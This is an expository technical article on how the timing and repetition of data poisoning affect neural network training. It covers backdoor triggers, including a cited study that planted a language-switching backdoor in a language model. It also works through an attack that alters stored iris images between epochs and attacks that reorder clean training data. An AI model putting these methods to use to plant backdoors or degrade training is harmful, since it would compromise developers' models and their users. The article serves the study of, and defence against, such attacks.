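# Timing and Repetition of Data Poisoning During Neural Network Training

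## Epochs, batches and what a poisoning schedule is

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. An attacker alters, adds or relabels some of the examples so that the model performs worse or behaves in a way the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Studies usually report what share of the data the attacker controlled, but the schedule of the tampering also matters. A neural network learns through a long series of small corrections, and a corrupted example affects only the corrections in which it is used. The same tampering can therefore have different results depending on whether it happens once, at intervals or throughout training, and on how much clean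 training follows.

### Loss, gradients and epochs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, for which the usual symbol is η, sets how far. If the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of some parameter and the learning rate is 0.1, the parameter goes down by 0.05. With θ for the parameters and L for the loss, the rule is:

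new θ = θ − η × (gradient of L at θ)

Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every parameter update would take too long, so training programs use a batch, a small group of examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* puts the usual batch size between 10 and 1,000. One update from one batch is a step (the glossary's word is "iteration"), and one full pass through the training set is an epoch. With 1,000 examples and batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps. Image classifiers commonly train for dozens or hundreds of epochs, while a large language model may train on most of its text only once.

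The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over the full dataset. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out that the two match only on average, and that the gradient from a single batch can be very far from that average. Training is therefore quite noisy even without an attacker. The batch gradient is itself an average over the examples in the batch, so one poisoned example in a batch of 100 contributes one of 100 equally weighted terms. It may still affect the average more than the others do, because examples the model gets badly wrong tend to produce large gradients, while examples it gets right produce gradients near zero.

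### What attackers want and how researchers measure it

The NIST taxonomy classifies any attack during a model's training as poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes directly with the parameters or the training process. For example, when many computers train a shared model by sending in updates, a dishonest participant can tamper with the updates it sends.

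An availability attack aims to make the model worse in general or slower to train. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for a loss of quality across all inputs, while Shumailov and colleagues use "availability" for the time and effort that training takes. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned examples teach the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 image attack that started this line of work, the attacker pasted a small patch onto some training images as the trigger and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. Targeted attacks change the model's answer on a few chosen inputs and need no trigger. Names vary between authors, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, files availability attacks under "untargeted".

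Older papers can use "poisoning" in a narrower sense. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) kept the word for attacks that lower accuracy on all legitimate inputs, and treated hidden triggers as a separate threat. Later usage covers both, but they still differ in that a network with a hidden trigger works normally on ordinary test data, so its owner can test it at length and find nothing wrong.

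For that reason, experiments on backdoors measure two things. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 20 attacks and 32 defences, defines clean accuracy as accuracy on untouched samples, and attack success rate as the share of samples with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) applied the same pair to a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and counted how often it switched with the trigger and how often it stayed in English without it. An availability attack has no trigger to test, so its effect is measured by clean accuracy or by clean loss, the model's average error on data that nobody has tampered with. Vassilev and colleagues note that routine performance monitoring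 usually detects such attacks.

### Three meanings of "frequency"

The frequency of a poisoning attack can mean how often the attacker acts, how many examples the attacker alters, or how often the model trains on an altered example. These quantities can differ by factors of thousands.

A poisoning round is one occasion on which the attacker alters the training data. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. *SoK* (2023), a study of backdoor triggers in image classification, defines it as the percentage of training images that carry the trigger, and tests rates from 0.5% to 2%, arguing that larger ones are often unrealistic. A poisoned exposure is one use of one poisoned example in a training step. Each additional epoch adds one exposure per poisoned example without changing the poisoning rate. The models in *SoK* trained for 20 epochs, so each poisoned image produced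 20 exposures.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 of them (1%) before training starts, and the developer then trains for 100 epochs. The attacker has acted only once, but the model has been exposed to poisoned images 50,000 times. If someone restores the 500 original images after the first epoch, the number of exposures falls to 500. A language model trained for one epoch on a corpus with 500 poisoned documents also gets 500 exposures.

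| What happens | Poisoning rounds | Examples altered | Poisoned exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 50,000 images altered, left in place for 100 epochs | 1 | 500 | 50,000 |
| The same 500 images altered, restored after one epoch | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 500 different images altered every tenth epoch, restored after one epoch each time | 10 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 documents altered in a corpus that the model reads once | 1 | 500 | 500 |

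The attacker with ten rounds does more work than the attacker in the first row but delivers a tenth as many poisoned exposures, because the altered images are later restored. An attacker who can reach the stored images between epochs, as in the iris recognition experiment, might alter 500 more each time and restore none. After 100 such rounds, every image is poisoned, and about 2.5 million of the 5 million total exposures have been to poisoned images.

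An attacker who poisons the data once, months before training, can produce what looks like regular repetition during training. The model receives a steady series of small pushes, whose spacing depends on the poisoning rate and the batch size. With batches of 100 images and a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch holds one poisoned image on average, and about 63% of batches are poisoned, meaning they hold at least one. At a rate of 0.1%, the lowest that Wu and colleagues test, roughly one batch in ten is poisoned, and at 0.01%, one in a hundred.

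A poisoning schedule specifies when poisoning starts, how long it lasts, how often poisoned data reach the model and how much arrives each time. The same number of exposures can follow very different schedules. A hundred exposures can come in one fully poisoned batch or in a hundred batches with one poisoned example each, and they can come at the beginning of training or at the end. When they come early, the attack's persistence also matters, meaning how much of its effect survives later training on clean data.

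### A one-parameter model

A very simple model with invented numbers illustrates why spacing and timing could make a difference. Nobody has fitted it to a poisoning experiment.

Let θ be a single parameter's shift from the value that minimizes the clean loss, and let λθ²/2 be the extra clean loss at that shift. The curvature λ is large for a steep, narrow valley in the loss and small for a wide, flat one. The gradient is λθ, so a clean step with learning rate η takes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. Each clean step therefore removes the same fraction, ηλ, of the remaining shift, and after m clean steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^m of the original shift remains. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the same equation, with a noise term added, to study ordinary training.

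Now let poison add a push of fixed strength g. A poisoned step makes the usual clean correction and also shifts θ by ηg.

With ηλ = 0.01, half of the shift from a single poisoned step is gone after 69 clean steps, and about 0.004% of it remains after 1,000 steps.

Suppose instead that the attacker poisons every p-th step, and write s for the shift just after a poisoned step. Over the next p steps the clean corrections shrink s to (1 − ηλ)^p × s, and the new poison adds ηg. The shift stops growing from one cycle to the next when the addition exactly replaces what the clean data removed, that is, when s = (1 − ηλ)^p × s + ηg. Solving for s gives:

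s = ηg / (1 − (1 − ηλ)^p)

For constant poisoning (p = 1), this equals g/λ, where the effects of the clean and poisoned data cancel. The table gives the values for ηλ = 0.01.

| Schedule | Shift just after a poisoned step | Extra clean loss, relative to constant poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Every step (p = 1) | 100 ηg | 1 |
| Every 10th step (p = 10) | about 10.5 ηg | about 1/91 |
| Every 100th step (p = 100) | about 1.6 ηg | about 1/4,000 |
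| Once | ηg, then fading | 1/10,000 at its highest |

The extra loss falls much faster than the shift because it depends on the square of the shift. With 100 times less poison, the shift just after a poisoned step, when it is largest, is about 63 times smaller, so the extra loss is roughly 4,000 times smaller. Averaged over a whole cycle, the shift is exactly 100 times smaller and the extra loss about 9,200 times smaller.

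An availability attacker, who wants to raise the clean loss, does almost none of the damage of constant poisoning if they can poison only one step in a hundred. But infrequent poisoning helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Liu and colleagues describe an early defence in which the training program monitors the loss and runs an accuracy check once the loss has passed a threshold a set number of times. Constant poisoning might well trigger that check when pushes of the same strength at every hundredth step would not.

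Ordinary batch noise makes the difference sharper. If the noise in each clean step randomly pushes the parameter by about ηg, as much as the poison does, then at ηλ = 0.01 the parameter varies around its best value with a standard deviation of about 7ηg. A constant shift of 100ηg is far outside that range, while a shift of 1.6ηg every hundred steps is well within it.

### Flat directions

These results depend on the curvature. Suppose ηλ is 0.00001 instead of 0.01. A single shift then loses only about 1% of its size in 1,000 clean steps and takes about 69,000 steps to fall by half. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) derives the limiting case, in which the curvature is exactly zero and gradient descent leaves the shift permanently unchanged. With ηλ = 0.00001, a shift also raises the clean loss by only a thousandth as much as a shift of the same size would with ηλ = 0.01 and the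 same learning rate.

Timing matters far less in such a flat direction. In a run of 1,000 steps, ten of them poisoned, the schedule makes a large difference in a direction where ηλ = 0.01. Ten poisoned steps at the very start leave less than a thousandth of ηg by the end. They leave 1.6ηg if they fall on every hundredth step, with the last one at the end of the run, and 9.6ηg if they are the final ten steps. In the flat direction, all three schedules leave between 9.9 and 10ηg, because the pushes add up and the number of poisoned steps decides the outcome. This is at least consistent with what Souly and colleagues found, that the count of poisoned documents, more than their share of the corpus, decides whether a language model learns a backdoor.

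Trained networks have many nearly flat directions. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) measured the curvature in every direction for small recurrent networks with 4,611 parameters each, and found almost all of it in about 23 directions. Curvature in the rest declined smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap between steep and flat directions. Fading times in the model are inversely proportional to curvature, so they would span a similar range, from a few steps to longer than any training run. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports curvatures mostly near zero in a small image network and in a simplified GPT, a text-predicting network, trained on Shakespeare. For GPT-2-Medium, an older language model with several hundred million parameters, *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026)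 attributes 94.5% of the total curvature to 34 directions.

A poisoned batch would normally push a network in both steep and flat directions. Later clean training would quickly remove the steep part of the shift but leave most of the flat part almost unchanged. Experiments on persistence are needed to determine whether what remains is enough to keep a backdoor working, because measurements of curvature cannot settle this.

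### Limits of the model

Real losses are not quadratic. Zhang and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that a smooth loss is approximately quadratic near any given point, and that very wide networks stay close to their starting point during training. Their version reproduced how real networks respond to batch size and to the choice of optimiser, the rule for updating parameters. This is decent evidence that the equation describes ordinary training, but weaker evidence about poisoning, since a strong enough push can carry a network out of the region where the approximation holds, perhaps into a different valley from which clean training does not return the network.

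The loss surface may not be a valley in every direction. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the curvatures of the loss surface for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and found large negative values, which means the surface bends downwards in some directions. In such a direction λ is negative, so the factor 1 − ηλ is greater than one and a shift grows with each clean step until the surface changes shape. The estimate is rough because it used short passages of text from one dataset and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data.

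Training programs also rarely use the plain rule with a fixed learning rate. Many add momentum, which carries part of each update into later steps, so a poisoned push keeps acting after its batch has passed. Most also lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. In the model, a lower η makes each new poisoned push smaller and makes older shifts fade more slowly, so the strength and duration of late poisoning's effect depend on the learning rate when it arrives.

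The assumption of a constant push g fits backdoors worst. As the model learns to give the attacker's answer on poisoned examples, its error on them falls and their gradient shrinks, so a backdoor can saturate. The success rate is also capped at 100%, and Souly and colleagues saw it level off near there in their language models. Image models can reach this limit early. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with only about 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, so ten times as many could not have raised the success rate tenfold.

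Adding a threshold to the one-parameter model gives a crude picture of this. If the backdoor works whenever the shift exceeds 0.5ηg, and ηλ stays at 0.01, poisoning every hundredth step holds the shift between about 0.58ηg and 1.6ηg, so the backdoor works throughout the cycle. Constant poisoning is equally successful but raises clean loss about 4,000 times as much. A single poisoned step works at first, but the shift drops below the threshold after 69 clean steps, so success depends on when training stops. If the threshold were 5ηg, poisoning every hundredth step would never produce a large enough shift, while poisoning every tenth step would keep the shift above the threshold throughout.

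## Poisoning stored images between epochs: the iris recognition experiment

An attacker with access to the training images during training can choose how often to alter them. In *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training*, Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues (2023) built such an attack on iris recognition and varied its frequency. Poisoning after every epoch did much more harm than poisoning once. But it also delivered three to four times as many poisoned exposures, so it is unclear from this experiment whether frequency itself made the difference.

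### The attack

Some training programs load their images into memory or temporary storage and reuse the same copy in every epoch. The attacker alters part of that copy between epochs. Al-qudah and colleagues argue that developers check their data before training and seldom look at it again, so the changes are likely to go unnoticed. They call the attack "gray box" because the attacker can change the stored images but does not know the network's design or use its gradients.

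To get that access, the attacker needs a flaw in the system. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) points out that ordinary hardware and software flaws can let an attacker into an AI system. The attack also works only if the training program reuses the altered copy, because rereading the originals from a protected disk in each epoch would discard the attacker's changes.

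The parameter α is the share of the training images that the attacker alters in each poisoning round. The experiments used values of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. A second parameter, β, is the interval between rounds, in epochs. The attacker acts after every epoch when β = 1, but only once, after the first epoch, when β = 10, which is the length of the whole training run.

The attacker selects a new set of images for each round. The attacker can choose the same image in different rounds, but not twice in one round. The altered images stay in the dataset until training ends.

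Al-qudah and colleagues tested two alterations. In one, the attacker pastes a patch from a picture of a human eye onto each selected image, choosing the patch's size and position at random. In the other, the attacker replaces the whole image with another from the training set. Neither alteration changes the label, so after a replacement, a picture of one person's eye will usually be labeled as another person's.

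### Data, networks and measures

The images came from CASIA Iris Subject Ageing, a Chinese research dataset. Al-qudah and colleagues used the 37,912 images that one sensor recorded in 2009, which show the left and right eyes of 48 people. Some of the images include glasses, half-closed eyes or poor lighting. The researchers set aside 100 images of each person for testing. If they used all the rest for training, the training set held 33,112 images, or about 690 per person.

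They trained three well-known types of image network, DenseNet, VGG and Xception, for ten epochs each at a learning rate of 0.01. For comparison, they trained each type on clean data as well. They then measured four things:

- The average loss change is the average difference between the loss in one epoch and the loss in the epoch before. It is negative when the loss falls over training.
- Output confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its chosen answer, averaged over the test images.
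- The F-score combines two shares: how many of a person's images the network recognises, and how many of the images it assigns to that person are really theirs. The version here gives all 48 people equal weight.
- The extra training time is the delay that the attack causes.

The first two were meant to show whether the attack worked, and the last two whether the developer would notice it.

### Results by schedule

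With poisoning after every epoch, the average loss change was positive in every experiment where α was at least 10%, so the loss was higher at the end of training than at the start. With a single round of poisoning, the average change was negative in every experiment, so the loss still fell, but more slowly than in clean training. Raising α increased the average change under both schedules.

Confidence followed the same pattern. For Xception with swapped images and α = 20%, mean confidence fell by 24.88% when the attacker acted after every epoch and by 5% when they acted once. The largest falls for DenseNet and VGG were 15.37% and 14.68%. When the attacker acted once, confidence fell only slightly, even at the higher values of α.

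The F-score changed much less. Al-qudah and colleagues report average losses of 1.2% for DenseNet, 1.5% for Xception and 1.9% for VGG. These averages include mild poisoning schedules, so they understate the effect of the severe ones. The largest loss was for VGG, with swapped images, α = 20% and poisoning after every epoch. The attack never added more than 63 seconds to training.

The two alterations had similar effects when the attacker acted once. With a round after every epoch, swaps did more damage than patches. (One sentence in the paper attaches this finding to the letter that stands for patches, but the largest falls it reports come from swaps.)

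### How the poison accumulates

Because altered images stay in the dataset, α equals the poisoning rate only after the first round. Each round misses a given image with probability 1 − α, so the image escapes k rounds with probability (1 − α)^k. The share of the dataset altered after k rounds is therefore, on average:

1 − (1 − α)^k

At α = 20%, this gives 20% after one round, 36% after two and 49% after three. A round after the tenth epoch would be too late to affect training, so only nine rounds matter, and they alter about 87% of the images. Al-qudah and colleagues stopped at α = 20% because other studies rarely poison more than that, but with a round after every epoch, the share of altered images passes 20% at the second round.

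The table shows the altered share in the last epoch and the total dose, which is the number of poisoned exposures divided by the number of training images. With one round, the altered share is α for nine epochs, so the dose is 9α. With nine rounds, the dose is the sum of the altered shares over epochs 2 to 10.

| α | Altered in last epoch, one round | Altered in last epoch, nine rounds | Dose, one round | Dose, nine rounds |
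|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 37% | 0.45 | 1.97 |
| 10% | 10% | 61% | 0.90 | 3.49 |
| 15% | 15% | 77% | 1.35 | 4.65 |
| 20% | 20% | 87% | 1.80 | 5.54 |

For Xception at α = 20%, the schedule with the larger fall in confidence also had about three times the total dose. At α = 5%, the ratio between the doses is more than four. Because frequency and total dose rise together throughout the experiment, either could explain the results.

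The single round leaves a fifth of the images altered from the second epoch to the last. At that rate, more than 99.9% of batches of 32 images would contain at least one altered image, so the single round is not an example of rare poisoning either. In effect, the experiment compares a constant level of poisoning with a rising one.

Even these figures understate the difference for patches. After nine rounds at α = 20%, the attacker will have selected about 56% of the images at least twice, and each of those can carry more than one patch. A second swap has no comparable effect, because the image and label already no longer match after the first.

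Two schedules in the experiment have nearly equal doses, 5% after every epoch (1.97) and 20% once (1.80). Al-qudah and colleagues do not discuss this pair. They report a rising loss in all the frequent-poisoning experiments from α = 10% upwards, which implies that at 5% the loss still fell in at least one case. It also fell in every experiment with a single round. So the sign of the loss change, their main evidence for the effect of frequency, may not separate these two schedules. The schedules also differ in more than frequency, since the frequent one delivers more of its poison late and ends with 37% of the images altered instead of 20%.

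### What the average loss change measures

Al-qudah and colleagues read a positive average loss change as a sign of noisy, unstable training. The formula cannot show that. Write ℓ₁ for the loss in the first epoch, ℓ₂ for the loss in the second, and so on. The average adds up the changes and divides by nine:

[(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + (ℓ₃ − ℓ₂) + … + (ℓ₁₀ − ℓ₉)] / 9 = (ℓ₁₀ − ℓ₁) / 9

In the average change, every loss between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Suppose one run has losses of 2, 1.5 and 1 over three epochs, while another has 2, 9 and 1. The second is much less stable, but the average change is −0.5 in both. The average size of the changes, ignoring their signs, would distinguish the two runs, since it is 0.5 in the first and 7.5 in the second.

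The printed formula starts one term earlier, with ℓ₁ − ℓ₀, and does not define ℓ₀. If ℓ₀ is the loss before training, the sum has ten terms and reduces to (ℓ₁₀ − ℓ₀)/9. The version starting from ℓ₁ fits the results better. A network that assigns equal probability to all 48 people has a loss of ln 48, about 3.87, so a rise from an untrained network's loss would usually mean that the trained network did worse than guessing.

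Another problem is that the measure starts from ℓ₁, which is always a loss on clean images because the first poisoning round comes after the first epoch. Al-qudah and colleagues do not say which images they used for the later losses, but their description suggests the ordinary training loss. If so, ℓ₁₀ comes from a much harder dataset, in which up to 87% of the images have changed. The measure could then rise even if the network had become no worse at recognising clean images.

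The paper's abstract describes this result as flipping the sign of the "loss gradient", meaning the change in loss from epoch to epoch, not the gradient in gradient descent.

### Swapped images as label noise

One can estimate how far the altered data alone would raise the loss. When an attacker swaps images at random and leaves the labels in place, the result is much the same as keeping the images and randomising some of the labels, which researchers call uniform label noise and have studied at length. One in 48 random swaps picks an image of the right person, so the share of wrong labels is slightly smaller than the share of altered images. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the share of wrong labels as η = p(c − 1)/c, where p is the share of labels that are random and c is the number of classes. With 87% of the images swapped, about 85%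 of the labels are wrong.

No network can predict random labels for images it has not memorised, and this sets a floor under the training loss. The floor is the entropy of the noisy labels, for which *Label Noise* (2023) gives a formula. When the images themselves are easy to tell apart, it reduces to:

floor = −(1 − η) ln(1 − η) − η ln(η/(c − 1))

With 48 people and α = 20%, the loss floor is about 1.25 after one round and 3.69 after nine. At α = 10% it is 0.70 and 2.98, and at α = 5% it is 0.38 and 2.05. A network that reached a loss of, say, 1.5 in its clean first epoch could still lower it after one round at any α in the experiment. After nine rounds, it could do so only by memorising wrong labels, even at α = 5%. The rising loss under frequent poisoning is therefore roughly what we would expect from the wrong labels alone, whether or not training became unstable.

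The same network can have a much lower loss on clean images. After one round at α = 20%, the ideal prediction gives the right person a probability of about 80%, so the loss on a clean image is 0.22, compared with 1.25 on the altered training set. After nine rounds, that probability drops to 15% and the clean loss rises to 1.88, which is still only about half the training loss.

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports an experiment with randomly flipped labels in which the model was right on more than 80% of the clean training samples and less than 30% of the poisoned ones. Its accuracy on test data was 80%, the same as on the clean samples. Averaging accuracy over all the training data would have considerably understated how well the model performed.

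Research on label noise also helps to explain the small F-score losses. Even when the right person gets only 15% of the labels, each of the other 47 people gets far fewer, about 1.8%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that with enough data a classifier can still choose correctly, because uniform noise leaves the order of the class probabilities unchanged. According to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), the accuracy of an ideal classifier collapses only when the share of wrong labels approaches (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. For 48 people that is about 98%, well above the share in any of the iris experiment's tests.

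Real networks come close to this ideal. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network stayed above 90% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, another network reached 85% with ten for every correct one. They argue that random labels push the network in many different directions and largely cancel out, while the correct labels keep pushing the same way.

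After nine rounds at α = 20%, the iris dataset has about six and a half swapped images for each untouched one, which is within the range that Rolnick and colleagues tested. This ratio slightly understates the difficulty for the iris networks, because swapping also destroys correctly labelled images. Only about 4,400 would remain, or 93 per person, and Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples is more harmful than adding wrong ones. However, the iris networks were trained on every image intact in the first epoch and most of them intact in the next two.

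Poisoning should reduce a network's confidence more than its accuracy. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) found in *ProSelfLC* that networks trained with severe label noise become much less confident than their accuracy would justify, at least until they start to memorise the wrong labels. This matches the iris results, in which confidence fell by up to 24.88% while the average F-score loss stayed below 2%. The drop in confidence could still matter in practice, because an iris scanner that rejects any match below a set confidence would lock out more authorised people. Al-qudah and colleagues did not test such a scanner.

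The size of the fall is harder to explain. If the swaps were independent and the network did not memorise them, one round at α = 20% should have brought mean confidence down to about 80%. The reported fall for Xception was only 5%. The network may have memorised the swaps, or the attacker may have copied a single random image into all the selected places in a round. The paper's description can be read in the second way, which would also fit its remark that the training set becomes "highly redundant". The other images would then keep their correct labels, so the network's confidence on them would fall little. The loss floor would then be somewhat lower, about 0.77 after one round at α = 20% and 3.35 after nine, but frequent poisoning would still raise it sharply.

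This analysis does not cover patches, because a small patch may leave enough of the iris visible to identify the person. In that case the label is still correct and the image is only harder to recognize.

### Variation between clean runs

Two clean training runs of the same network differ because each starts from different random parameters and goes through the data in a different order. Al-qudah and colleagues report no repeated clean runs, random seeds or error bars. They mention cross-validation, which normally involves training on several splits of the data, but don't report how much the results varied between splits.

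*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) provides a rough yardstick for how much test accuracy varies between training runs. Jordan trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. With four epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 6.6 points apart. With 16 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.19 points and the range was 1.7. The iris networks trained for ten epochs, which is between these two lengths.

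If iris networks vary by similar amounts, the average F-score losses of 1.2 to 1.9% are probably too large to be due to chance alone, but they are still imprecise. If each clean baseline was a single run, an unusually high score in that run would inflate every loss measured against it, and averaging over many poisoned runs would not remove the error. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two schedules would mean very little. The iris test set is also about half the size of CIFAR-10's, which tends to add variation.

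Chance is a much weaker explanation for the overall effect of the schedule. More frequent poisoning gave worse loss and confidence in all the experiments, across three networks and four values of α, and the gap between 5% and 24.88% is large. The schedules very likely differed in their effects, but it is unclear whether the number of rounds or the amount of poison caused the difference.

Other poisoning studies have handled variation between training runs more carefully. For example, *MetaPoison* (2020) plots training curves from different random seeds on both poisoned and unpoisoned data, so readers can compare the poison's effect with the ordinary variation between models.

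### A dose-matched comparison

The simplest improvement would be to keep the same attack but match the doses. Nine rounds at α = 20% give a dose of 5.54. A single round after the first epoch gives the same dose if it alters 61.5% of the images. To match nine rounds at 5%, the single round would have to alter 21.9%. Al-qudah and colleagues have published their code, so these runs should be easy to do. But the two schedules would still differ in timing, because the altered share stays constant after a single round but grows over the nine rounds.

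Separating frequency from timing as well requires an attacker who restores the images. Suppose the experimenter picks 36% of the training images and assigns each a fixed replacement from another person. Every selected image is swapped for exactly one epoch and then put back. The schedules differ only in when the swaps happen:

| Schedule | Poisoned epochs | Share swapped in each | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
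| Every epoch | 2 to 10 | 4% | 0.36 |
| Every third epoch | 3, 6 and 9 | 12% | 0.36 |
| Once | 6 | 36% | 0.36 |

All three use the same images, replacements and number of poisoned exposures, and in all three the average poisoned exposure falls in epoch 6. The total number of exposures is the number of rounds multiplied by the size of each round, so keeping the total fixed while changing the number of rounds means changing their size. The iris experiment kept the size fixed and let the total vary. Testing whether spreading out a given amount of poison makes it more or less harmful requires a fixed total. This matters because the total may be the main influence, as Souly and colleagues found with backdoors in language models.

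The schedules also differ in how long ago the last swap was. In the one-parameter model, this alone would change the result, since clean steps gradually undo earlier pushes. Extra runs with a single round in epoch 3 or epoch 9 would measure that effect. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) used the same approach when they blurred all of CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, varied the starting epoch between runs, and measured final accuracy. Blurring that began around epoch 30 did the most damage, and later blurring did little or no damage.

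The results from Achille and colleagues suggest that swapped images might do less lasting harm than blurred ones. When they temporarily scrambled the labels, the network soon recovered its normal accuracy after the correct labels returned. They exchanged whole classes, which is more orderly than random swapping, so the result may not apply to the iris experiment. If it does, most of the harm in that experiment came from poison that was still in the dataset when training stopped, and a test at the end of training would miss most of the effect of any poisoned images that had been restored earlier. The experimenter should therefore test the network after every epoch.

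Each test should measure loss on untouched images and loss on swapped images separately. Every schedule and the clean baseline also need several runs, using the same set of random seeds for each. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.5 percentage points, ten runs per schedule give a standard error of about 0.22 points for the difference between two schedules, which would be enough to detect a half-point difference with moderate confidence.

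A study of DNA models already has most of the necessary tools. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) planted backdoors in networks they trained to predict DNA sequences. Their software for the smaller of two models places a fixed number of poisoned sequences either at even intervals or with increasing density. The increasing schedule puts half of them in the last 29% of training. The initial parameters and the clean sequences are identical across runs, so a poisoned run differs from the clean run only where a poisoned sequence replaces a clean one.

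Koilakos and colleagues did not compare the two placements. Their main results come from runs in which the poison increased over time, and no backdoor worked until about 0.35% of the sequences seen so far had been poisoned. By then the models had also trained for longer and were receiving poison at a faster rate, so these runs can't separate the effects of dose and timing either. Training on the same number of poisoned sequences at even intervals would show whether the threshold depends on the schedule.

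## Changing only the order of clean data, for one epoch or for all

In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can also harm training just by controlling the order in which clean examples reach the model. No example is altered, so the poisoning rate is zero. In two of their three kinds of attack, the model still sees every example exactly once per epoch, so any damage must come from timing.

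The attacker sits between the stored data and the training program, for example in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that picks random samples. The weaker version of the attacker can't see the model and knows nothing about the data in advance.

### Why order matters

Take one epoch of N steps that starts from parameters θ₁. Write gⱼ for the gradient of batch j at θ₁, and Hⱼ for that batch's curvature there (with many parameters, this is a matrix of second derivatives). Shumailov and colleagues expand the result of plain gradient descent as follows:

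θ after the epoch = θ₁ − η × (sum of all gⱼ) + η² × (sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j) + terms of order N³η³

The first sum is the same in any order. The second appears because each batch changes the gradients of later batches. If batch k comes before batch j, it moves the parameters by −ηgₖ, which changes batch j's gradient by −ηHⱼgₖ. Swapping the two batches replaces Hⱼgₖ with Hₖgⱼ.

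For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and trains on two batches. Batch A has gradient 2 and curvature 1, batch B has gradient 1 and curvature 5, and the learning rate η is 0.1. If A comes first, the parameter falls to −0.2. Batch B's gradient is then 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0, so the parameter stays at −0.2. If B comes first, the parameter falls to −0.1 and then, because A's gradient is now 1.9, to −0.29. With η = 0.01, the parameter ends at −0.029 if A comes first and −0.0299 if B does. Making the learning rate ten times smaller therefore makes the gap between the two orders a hundred times smaller.

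The expansion is accurate only if Nη is small. An epoch of CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps with batches of 128, so at η = 0.1, Nη is about 39, and the omitted terms could be as large as the ones in the formula. The expansion explains why order can matter, but it does not predict how much a particular order will reduce accuracy.

### Reordering, reshuffling and replacing

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three attacks. In batch reordering, the attacker changes the order of the batches but not their contents. In batch reshuffling, the attacker moves individual examples between batches, but still uses each example once per epoch. In batch replacement, some examples can appear several times and others not at all.

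Choosing the order that maximises the η² term would take too much computation, so the attacker sorts by loss as a proxy for gradient size. An attacker who cannot see the model trains a smaller surrogate model on the same stream of data and uses its losses. The attacker only collects data during the first epoch, and from then on can send examples or batches from low loss to high, from high to low, or in one of two patterns that alternate between the ends of the sorted list.

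Reshuffling is much more powerful than reordering, and the theory gives a reason. For a single parameter and a small learning rate, Shumailov and colleagues derive a condition under which sorting is certain to increase the order-dependent term. If the batch gradients follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the curvature always lies between m and M, the condition is:

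σ/μ ≥ √π × (M/m − 1)

The attacker therefore needs batches whose gradients differ widely. Random batches have similar gradients, because averaging over 32 examples makes the spread √32 (about 5.7) times smaller than between single examples. Reordering the batches doesn't widen this spread, but reshuffling examples among them restores most of the original spread by grouping similar examples together.

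The same contrast appeared when they fitted a straight line, which has only two parameters. With one data point per step, sorted by error, the parameters kept swinging around the correct values, but with batches of four the swings shrank and the fit converged.

### Attacking every epoch or only the tenth

In their main test on CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, for 100 epochs and used the much smaller LeNet-5 as the surrogate.

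| Attack | Attacked epochs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 90.5% |
| Reshuffling examples | 2 to 100 | 26–31% at best, then near chance (10%) |
| Reordering stored batches | 2 to 100 | 78–80% |
| Low-to-high reordering | 10 only | 3% lower at epoch 100 |

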